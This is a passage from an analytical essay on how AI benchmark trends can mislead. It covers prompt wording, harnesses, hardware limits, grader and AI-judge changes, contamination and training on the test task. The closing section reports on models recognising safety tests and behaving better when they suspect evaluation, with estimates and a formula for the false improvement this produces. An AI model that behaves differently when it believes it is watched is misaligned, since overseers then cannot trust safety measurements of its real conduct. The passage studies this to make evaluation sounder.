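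The jump is obvious in a plot of these scores, but several small changes are harder to spot. If the team instead upgrades its software after months 3, 6 and 9, and each upgrade adds 2 points, a fitted line has a slope of 0.63 points a month and an R-squared of 0.94. With a little noise, the plot would look like steady progress.

Even a condition that never changes can affect the slope, if it suits some versions of the model better than others.

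### Prompts

Prompt sensitivity is how much a score changes when the prompt's wording or format changes but the task stays the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured it on 53 tasks by varying only formatting, such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. For each task, they drew ten formats at random and subtracted the worst score from the best. The median difference was 7.5 points. In the most extreme case, the open model LLaMA-2-13B scored 76 points higher with one format than with another.

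Those models are long superseded, and the average scores of later ones seem to change less. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the original wording of test questions with paraphrases. On one test, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.4% to an average of 90.5%, and the older GPT-3.5 fell from 44.8% to 43.3%. A team that reworded this test halfway through a series would record a decline, and a larger one for the better model. On a harder test, GPT-4.1's average hardly changed, from 38.3% to 37.4%, but it got 49.2% of the questions right under at least one wording and 25.0% right under all of them. Noise in the model's answers may account for some of that gap.

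*Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tests more recent models. When the questions were paraphrased, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 overtook the project's own search system, scoring 77 and 74 against its 66. The paper treats Claude's score with caution because Claude wrote the paraphrases. There is no simple rule for predicting which models will be sensitive to prompt wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares 50 open models from six families and concludes that several factors influence prompt sensitivity.

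Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. A common way to mark multiple-choice tests ignores what the model would write. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and takes the highest as the answer. Hua and colleagues compared this with an AI judge, a second language model that read the written answer and checked it against the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open model Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives these judged scores a range of 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation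 and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

Automatic grading can be stable if it is flexible enough. Hua and colleagues graded a set of mathematics problems with a program that simplifies expressions before comparing them, and its scores varied as little as the judge's. The GPT-4 code that failed in June 2023 because of its formatting marks fits their argument, since the code inside the marks was often correct.

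Their human check shows that wording still matters. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions as right or wrong under all twelve templates. All twelve answers were marked the same on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA-Diamond. The average stayed steady because gains and losses mostly cancelled. This cancelling is less reliable on a test with 50 questions than on one with hundreds, where rewording the prompt may hardly move the trend.

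Keeping the prompt fixed seems the obvious precaution, and it does remove whatever effect the prompt has on all versions alike. It leaves any effect that differs between versions. Consider two versions of an imaginary model under two equally reasonable prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70 | 64 | 67 |
| New version | 68 | 72 | 70 |

A team that always uses prompt A finds a decline of 2 points, while a team that always uses prompt B finds an improvement of 8. Each team has measured how well each version does with its chosen prompt, as it intended, but neither has measured the average improvement of 3 points across the two prompts. Statisticians call it an interaction when the change between versions depends on the prompt in this way.

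Sclar and colleagues found interactions of this kind throughout their data. How well a format suited one model was only weakly related to how well it suited another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points under a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

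*LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) reused an earlier study's prompt word for word to compare new models with older published results on questions about charts. Claude 4.5 did worse than expected, especially compared with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The researchers found that it wrote long explanations where their marking script expected a letter. A structured answer format would have avoided the problem, but changing the prompt would have made the results no longer comparable with those of the older models. A team that refined its prompt on an old version of a model faces the same choice, and keeping that prompt will tend to favour the old version.

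### Software

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, moved its tests from one software platform to another in January 2026. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It had used its own platform, Vivaria, since 2023 and replaced it with Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK's AI Security Institute. Before relying on the new platform, METR compared five models on both, using the same tasks:

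| Model | Horizon on Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon on Inspect (minutes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

METR's published intervals for these horizons are wide, and each model's Inspect estimate lies well inside its Vivaria interval. But those intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both platforms ran the same tasks, so METR also compared each model's success rates task by task. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on Vivaria. If the platforms were equivalent and the five comparisons independent, two or more would reach significance by chance only about 2% of the time. METR suggests that these two models were somewhat sensitive to prompts and tools, and that Vivaria's happened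 to suit them slightly better.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34%, but the paired test found no significant difference in its success rates. Only 14 tasks in the old set would take a person eight hours or more, so a few results on long tasks can probably change a strong model's horizon a lot.

The platform matters little for a trend as steep as METR's, but more for comparisons between neighbouring models. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 31-fold on Vivaria (about 5 doublings) and 45-fold on Inspect (about 5.5). From o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it grew 30% on Vivaria and 110% on Inspect. When METR ran three of the models on both platforms with its new set of tasks, the horizons nearly matched: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. METR attributes most of the revision in its published horizons to the new task set and random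 noise.

The difference between harnesses can be far larger. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, scored by how efficiently a model solves them compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the day of its launch in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses the earlier part of a long session into a summary, a technique known as compaction. The two headline scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through before acting. With effort matched, the gap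 is still large:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effect of effort also depends on the harness. Changing effort moves the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter, where scores are close to the maximum. An evaluator who used only the Provider Adapter might conclude that effort hardly matters.

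Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 55 points. The change of harness adds the other 37 points of the 92-point gap. The 55-point improvement is still very large, but a line drawn from 7.8 to 99.9 overstates it by two-thirds.

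No single correction for the harness would work for every model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's launch, reports a similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score rose 25 points, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra gained 37 points on a different set of games.

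OpenAI argues that the official harness put Sol at a disadvantage because the company trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning. ARC Prize wanted a minimal harness that treated every provider's model alike. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objected to harnesses built for the test but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

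Both sides have a reasonable case because they want to measure different things. A neutral harness shows what successive models can do with the same limited help, while a provider's own settings come closer to what its customers get. Either can be used for a trend if every point comes from the same kind of harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, so readers can plot a separate trend for each.

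### Hardware

In tests of computer work, the model needs a machine as well as a harness. Each attempt runs in a container, a walled-off share of a machine where the model can install and run programs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic followed those recommendations, but its scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of its attempts failed because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

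The cause was how strictly each system enforced the limits. Anthropic's system treated the recommended amount as both a guarantee and a ceiling, so it shut down any container whose memory use rose above the limit, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed the limit briefly. Two testers could therefore follow the same written specification and still run different tests.

The six allowances that Anthropic then compared ran from the strict recommendation to no limit at all. These are the results for the two ends of the range and the point where the effect changed:

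| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | – |
| 3 times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to about three times the specification, mainly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the score rose by less, and the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.40). Most attempts that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway.

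Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that only work with plenty of memory, such as installing large software libraries or running heavy test suites, so the added resources made the test easier as well as more reliable.

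A trend can therefore rise because a team moved to larger machines. Even if the machines stay the same, their size can affect the trend. In one Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of Python libraries. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. If a new version of a model installs the libraries and its predecessor did not, a fixed tight limit will put the new version at a disadvantage, as a fixed prompt can.

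The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic gave the model up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. If the model solved about 70% of the problems and answer noise made up half the variance, the standard error of that difference would be about 1 point, and the rise would be 1.6 standard errors from zero. However, the score went up with each increase in memory, as it should if the effect is real.

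Anthropic noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly and some tasks have time limits. It did not measure this effect, so it remains unconfirmed. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps of less than 3 points on leaderboards for this kind of test unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Gaps that small between neighbouring points in a series deserve the same scepticism if the hardware behind them is unknown.

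Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output length limit. It produced 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

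### Graders

Grader errors can lower the scores of better models more than those of weaker ones. Suppose a grading program rejects 5% of correct answers. A model that solves 60% of the tasks scores 57%, and a later model that solves 90% scores 85.5%. The measured gain is 28.5 points, slightly less than the true gain of 30. If someone repairs the grader between the two runs without rescoring the first model, the measured gain becomes 33 points, which overstates the improvement.

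Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a correction to the grading of Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles of which Anthropic uses 35. According to a note below the results chart, the scores may not match earlier ones because Anthropic found that the grader had marked some successful submissions as wrong. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles in each of ten attempts. Combining this 100% with older models' scores from earlier documents would mix two grading methods and probably make the fitted line too steep.

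When the grader is an AI model, a change in its version can also shift scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same machine-learning proposals to an old and a new version of each of three open models, so any difference in scores came from the judge. They tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher, and it did not hold. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new version of Gemma was stricter on a small set of specially chosen proposals, but on the larger pool the difference could have been due to chance.

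The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a separate, relevant explanation for each proposal and could tell sound proposals from flawed ones when asked to list defects, but its scores no longer reflected those differences. If a team used that judge to choose the top 30% of proposals, 59% of its selection would change. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same judge could still distinguish good from bad when it scored code reviews, so the fault depended on both the prompt and the subject.

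Zhang and Yang separate three kinds of failure, each of which would affect a trend differently:

- **Origin.** The new judge is more lenient or more severe throughout but ranks the answers in the same order. The trend gets a step at the date of the change, and the team can remove it by converting old scores to the new scale.
- **Order.** The new judge ranks the answers differently. No conversion can repair this, because two answers with the same old score may deserve different new ones. The team has to mark the old answers again.
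- **Resolution.** The new judge gives nearly everything the same score. The trend goes flat whatever the model does, and the team should not use the judge.

They propose scoring about 200 carefully chosen examples with a new judge before relying on it, which is enough to tell these failures apart. They set their thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the rule gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of judges.

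*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how large a false trend can be. The study used school essays, including 977 from practice for Brazil's national examination, which scores essays from 0 to 1,000. It compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and in every pair the severity of the marking changed by more than chance would explain. With the largest change, a school that switched judges between two years would have seen its pupils' scores fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. Adjusting the scores against a sample of essays marked by people reduced this false decline to 0.1 points.

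All of Sunkavalli's judges ran on one commercial platform, so the comparisons cannot separate changes in the weights from changes in the surrounding software, though both affect users of the scores in the same way. The study also lost a judge partway through when the provider withdrew access. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) had warned that long-running evaluations could lose judges this way, and that providers could update judges without notice. Sunkavalli found that rescoring the same 20 essays at intervals would have detected four of the five shifts, while detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays.

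Editing a judge's prompt can change its scores even when the judge model stays the same. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that small prompt changes can move a judge's agreement with the reference marks by 1 to 5 points, although the size and direction of the effect depend on the models involved. Changing the judge's temperature moved agreement by at most 0.6 points. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts with the same meaning led GPT-4.1-mini to prefer the same answer on only seven questions out of ten, though the sample was very small. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a substantially reworded judge prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own checks.

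Hua and colleagues reduced prompt sensitivity by using an AI judge, but these findings complicate their case. *JudgeSense* (2026) replies that researchers then have to measure the judge's own sensitivity. Hua and colleagues tried a second judge on ARC-Challenge and got almost identical scores, but their judges only had to compare an answer with a known correct one. The large shifts come from tasks like judging the quality of an essay or a proposal, which leave much more room for a judge's own standards.

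Even a judge that never changes can produce a false trend. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it judge drift when a fixed judge gradually stops agreeing with people because the material it marks has changed. For example, a judge that people checked on an old model's short answers may be less reliable on a new model's long ones. Nobody can tell from the average score alone whether the model or the judge is responsible. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem by deliberately changing the judge, in one case replacing it with a smaller model and in another telling the same model to choose the lower of two scores when unsure. Either change would alter the scores of a model that had stayed the same.

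A team that saves every answer can check a new grader without rerunning the old model. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether a change requires rerunning or only regrading. A change in the first number means that testers must rerun the models, because the tasks, prompts or resources have changed. A change in the second means that they only need to regrade the saved answers, and a change in the third means that the old scores still hold. Rerunning old models is harder than regrading saved answers. When METR updated its tests, it produced new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

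## Can familiarity with the test produce the trend?

Even when test conditions are fixed, a trend can mislead if newer models are more familiar with the test. A newer model may have been trained on the test's questions or answers, which is called contamination. It may have been trained on tasks of the same type without seeing the actual questions. It may also be better at recognising when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

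In each case the model has changed, because its weights differ from its predecessor's. But people usually take a rising line on a programming test to mean better programming, and a falling line on a safety test to mean better conduct in ordinary use. Familiarity with the test can produce either line without the improvement people infer from it.

Familiarity of this kind comes from training, so it can't grow across repeated runs of a model whose weights stay fixed. However, a model with internet access may look the answers up, and more answers appear online as a test gets older. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation prevents this on the software-repair test of that name by cutting off network access and deleting the part of each project's history that postdates the bug report, which includes the human programmers' fix. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard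 questions, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the questions and marks an answer wrong if the model took it from such a source.

### Why contamination looks like progress

A public test keeps the same questions for years, while people post them, discuss them and copy them into other datasets. Each new model usually learns from a later and larger copy of the web than the last one did, so later models have had more opportunity to see the answers. Their developers have also had more time to improve them, and a line fitted to the scores can't separate the effect of seeing the answers from real improvement.

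Suppose a model would solve a share p of the questions unaided, and remembers the answers to a share c of them, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Then

score = p + c(1 − p)

Suppose four successive models would each solve 60% of a test's questions unaided, but have memorized 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the answers. They score 60, 64, 68 and 72. The fitted line rises 4 points per model with an R-squared of 1, and no jump would prompt an analyst to look for a cause. The effect is smaller for strong models, since a model that solves 90% unaided gains only 1 point from each extra 10% of answers. It is larger if the memorized answers are mostly to questions the model would otherwise have missed.

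Developers try to remove test questions from training data, usually by searching for matching text. In its review of earlier research, *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that such searches miss paraphrased questions and datasets derived from a test without copying it exactly. It also describes how a developer can fit a model to a test even when the training data contains none of its questions, by checking many versions of the model against the test and keeping the ones that score best.

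### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that led the company to drop the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It found faulty test cases and contamination, which affect a trend in different ways.

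The faulty cases are a grading problem. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). Most often, the automatic checks required a detail missing from the task description and so rejected correct solutions. Such faults hold scores down. The 59.4% figure describes only how OpenAI's reviewers judged the hardest tasks, though it has sometimes been read as a contamination rate.

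The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and many model developers train on open-source code. OpenAI found evidence of contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns each, varying the prompts to draw out what they remembered. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the human programmers' fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID, and included the correct line numbers. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

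Contamination matters most where a task is also faulty, because a model that has memorized the fix can supply a detail the task description leaves out. In one task, the checks required a setting called "edit_only", which the description never clearly asked for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting was introduced around that version of the software. On the 500-task test, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If memory explained all 31, they would have inflated its score by 6.2 percentage points, but good programmers can sometimes infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code.

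The same doubt applies to later scores. Anthropic reports 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, or about 31 failures in 500 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 51 of the 82 tasks with serious faults, by reproducing memorized fixes, by guessing well, or because the faults were less serious than the reviewers thought.

OpenAI's examples are convincing evidence that these models were trained on some of the answers, but much weaker evidence about the trend. The article does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized or how many points this added. OpenAI also questioned only three models of about the same age, and exposure distorts a trend only if it differs between the models being compared. OpenAI's claim that gains on the test increasingly reflect exposure is plausible, but it goes further than the published evidence.

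OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which its questioning found fewer and milder cases. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the tasks were broken, which was again a grading problem.

### What the checks can find, and what they miss

The clearest check is to give old and new models new, unpublished questions. If the newer model leads by as much on these as on the public test, remembered answers can't explain its lead. A single model's drop from old questions to new ones is harder to interpret, because the new ones may be more difficult. This check can't rule out that the newer model had more practice with that type of question.

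Questions dated after a model's training give similar protection at less cost. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after Mythos Preview's training data ended. On its six problems, Anthropic measured 97.6% for Mythos Preview and 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview cannot have memorised the official solutions, so that does not explain the 55-point gap. The check is still limited because six problems are a small sample, competition problems reuse old techniques, and outsiders have to take the developer's word for when the training data ended. Two of the three AI judges were also Anthropic models, although the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault with 58 of the 60 proofs.

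Altered copies of old questions test more directly whether a model is reciting remembered answers. CharXiv Reasoning consists of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic searched its training data for a selection of these questions with distinctive answers, and found most of them together with their answers. It then altered 100 questions by hand so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest series on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that was reciting would do worse on the altered questions than on the originals, but Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better.

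This negative result is valuable because the exposure was certain. Finding test answers in the training data does not establish that they raised the score. But the altered items may have been slightly easier, which could hide some memorisation, and a model that has learned a chart in training has an advantage on both versions of a question about it. With 100 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points at a score of 86%, Mythos Preview's result on the full test. The check could miss an inflation of a few points, though that would matter little next to Mythos Preview's 13-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6.

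Some tests cannot be altered in this way. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test built from exam and textbook material, in its training data. It could not rewrite enough of the questions while keeping them equally difficult, so it left the test out of its report, and a plot of MMMU-Pro scores across models therefore has no point for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic found probable contamination in BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Mythos Preview got 24.0% right with no search tools and no reasoning beforehand, when it had to answer largely from memory. Some of the replies were long and contained real deduction, so Anthropic considers the figure among short replies, 15.1%, a better upper limit on memorisation.

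With search tools, Mythos Preview scored 86.9%, 3.2 points above Opus 4.6's 83.7%. If Mythos Preview remembered 15.1% of the answers, spread evenly over easy and hard questions, the contamination formula gives it a score of 84.6% without those memories, so they would have added about 2.3 points. Opus 4.6 may have remembered some answers too, in which case correcting both scores would leave more of the lead intact. Without the same check on both models, we can't tell how much of this small rise came from better searching.

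For the SWE-bench tests, Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation in the models' solutions. A Claude model compared each solution with the human one and estimated the probability that it was memorised, using clues such as identical comments in the code. Anthropic removed every problem on which any of the compared models appeared to have memorised the solution, then rescored all the models on the rest. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of each test, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original leads on the three tests ranged from 9.5 to 24.4 points, so most of the improvement remained.

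Anthropic repeated the calculation at every level of strictness, which guards against choosing a convenient one. Adding the suspicious problems back lowered the older models' scores but hardly changed Mythos Preview's, as would happen if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder ones. The method misses memorisation that leaves no matching text, such as knowing which part of a program to repair. It can also wrongly flag a problem, since a capable model may write the same short fix as a human without having seen it.

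### METR's private tasks

METR bases its time horizons on 228 tasks, of which 34 are public and the rest are private. Leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon by 5% to 10% in either direction for most models, but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR traced the gap to a handful of tasks, though contamination would produce the same pattern. Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, already had perfect results on all but six of the public tasks. Four of those six came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in which the model has to make something work as well as possible. The average success rate on these four rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 96.5% for Opus 4.6.

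All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so leaving out the public tasks also leaves out a whole type of work. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimisation problems of this kind, including ones outside METR's test. A model with this strength would show the same gap even with no prior exposure to RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. METR suspects the gap just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

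Another of METR's calculations supports this suspicion. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. If better results can lower the horizon by 3 hours, a 5-hour drop from removing 34 tasks is weak evidence of cheating or leakage. The 5-hour drop is a factor of 1.7, and METR's published intervals, which account for the choice of tasks, often extend to a factor of two in each direction.

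None of this rules out contamination. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training data, and a paraphrased copy of a task could be in it without the company noticing. Testing Opus 4.6 on private optimisation tasks of similar length would be more informative. Contamination would be a much less plausible explanation if the model did equally well on those, and hard to dismiss if it did much worse.

### Practising the type of task

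A developer can prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. Some developers add question-and-answer exercises to the general text a model first trains on, and others choose that text by checking which mixture leads to the best test scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to choose the text. The method scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to test questions, then trains a classifier to pick similar documents from the full collection. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the questions, so the method doesn't depend on finding copies.

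Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but wanted to know how much of the apparent progress between older and newer models it explained. They tested 56 open models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). All of these models have long been superseded.

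Newer models often use more computing power in training, which improves scores by itself. To separate this effect, the researchers fitted

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is the computation used in training, and c is the value of log C at which a model starts to do better than guessing. The slope α is the gain from more computation. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computation.

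The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. They also tried to recreate the original gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models only.

| Comparison | MMLU gap (points) | GSM8K gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
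| The same models after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice against older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Both of those groups after further equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The gaps of about half a point are not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the practice than newer ones did, as expected if the newer ones had already had a lot of it.

A further experiment separates practice from contamination. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, testers traditionally take the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage when scored this way. When the researchers presented the same questions with four listed options, as in MMLU, newer models had an advantage about as large as on MMLU. Memorised ARC questions should have helped in the old format too, so the newer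 models had most likely become better at handling multiple-choice questions.

That is a real change in the model, and it is useful for answering multiple-choice questions, but the 7 points do not mean that newer models know more. The GSM8K result is more open to dispute, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach mathematics as well as the test format. If so, equal scores after this training show that the older models could catch up easily, but the newer ones were still better at school mathematics when they were released.

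The study also compares models at equal computation, while a trend over time includes the growth in computation. After equal practice, computation predicted scores even better than before, with an R-squared of 0.99 on MMLU and 0.96 on GSM8K. Larger, newer models still scored higher, but there was no longer evidence that developers had learned to get more out of the same amount of computation.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models equal practice on each of 24 tests in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a later study that shares two of its three authors with the original. They measured how well the tests agreed on the ranking of the models with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two tests ordered about 88% of pairs alike, compared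 with 76% before. Unequal practice had evidently been distorting the rankings. The study did not repeat the comparison of older and newer models, so it supports the general idea more than the original finding.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, identify a weakness in this method. When they fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four sets of 1,000 practice examples, its accuracy on a standard mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. The choice of practice material could therefore decide the outcome of a comparison.

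Wang and Heckel's alternative uses almost no practice material. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers. In the second step, it gets a reward whenever its reply agrees with the majority of its own replies. Training on the test questions could contaminate the results, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of a test and scored them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

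They used this to compare a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that various research groups had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher than the original on average, but this lead almost disappeared after the alternative training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version trained on the output of a much stronger model, did keep its advantage, which suggests that the method can still detect a real improvement. However, different groups published the scores behind the 27-point lead, so differences in test conditions may account for some of it.

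### Recognising the test

Safety tests often put a model in an invented situation and record how often it behaves badly. The result is supposed to predict its behaviour with real users. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate depends on how often that happens:

measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × k

In this formula, a is the share of test situations the model recognises, u is its rate of bad behaviour in situations it doesn't recognise, and k is its rate of bad behaviour in situations it recognises.

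Two versions of a model might both misbehave in 10% of the situations they don't recognise as tests and 2% of those they do. If the older version recognises 10% of the tests and the newer one recognises 50%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.2% to 6.0%, a drop of about a third. The newer version has become better at spotting tests, but it is no safer than the older one with a user it believes is real.

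The false improvement equals the rise in recognition multiplied by the difference between u and k, so this mechanism can explain a large improvement only if recognition rises a lot and the model behaves very differently when it recognises a test. Testers can also cause a false trend by making their scenarios more realistic, because an unchanged model will then recognise fewer of them and its measured behaviour will get worse.

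Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives estimates relating to both parts. The company runs automated audits in which one AI model leads another through a wide range of invented scenarios. To find out whether Mythos Preview recognised these as tests, Anthropic read what the model wrote and used a tool that translates its internal activity into ordinary language. Excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, 9.4% were ambiguous and 83.0% showed none. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model did not mention the test in its reply or its written reasoning.

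In one scenario, a user asked Mythos Preview, acting as a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the tool described its internal activity as concerned with a safety evaluation. In 465 transcripts of real programming work inside Anthropic, the tool found signs of test awareness in only about 0.3% of turns. The model therefore reacts differently to tests, although ordinary programming gives it less reason to suspect a test than the high-stakes situations in the audits.

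Recognition looks more common when counted by whole conversation, which matters because a single moment of suspicion may affect everything that follows. About 29% of the conversations in the audits showed some sign of unspoken awareness. If Mythos Preview never misbehaved in those conversations, but would have misbehaved as often as it did in the others had it suspected nothing, its true rate of bad behaviour would be 1.4 times the measured rate. That is close to the worst case if the tool catches all the recognition, but Anthropic's second detection method agreed with it only weakly, so both may have missed some.

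Anthropic also tested the effect on behaviour directly, in an early version of the model. It identified patterns of internal activity associated with being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently under observation, and weakened each of them while the model went through the audits. As a control, it weakened patterns unrelated to testing, such as one for the difference between a train arriving and leaving, to check whether the interference changed behaviour by itself.

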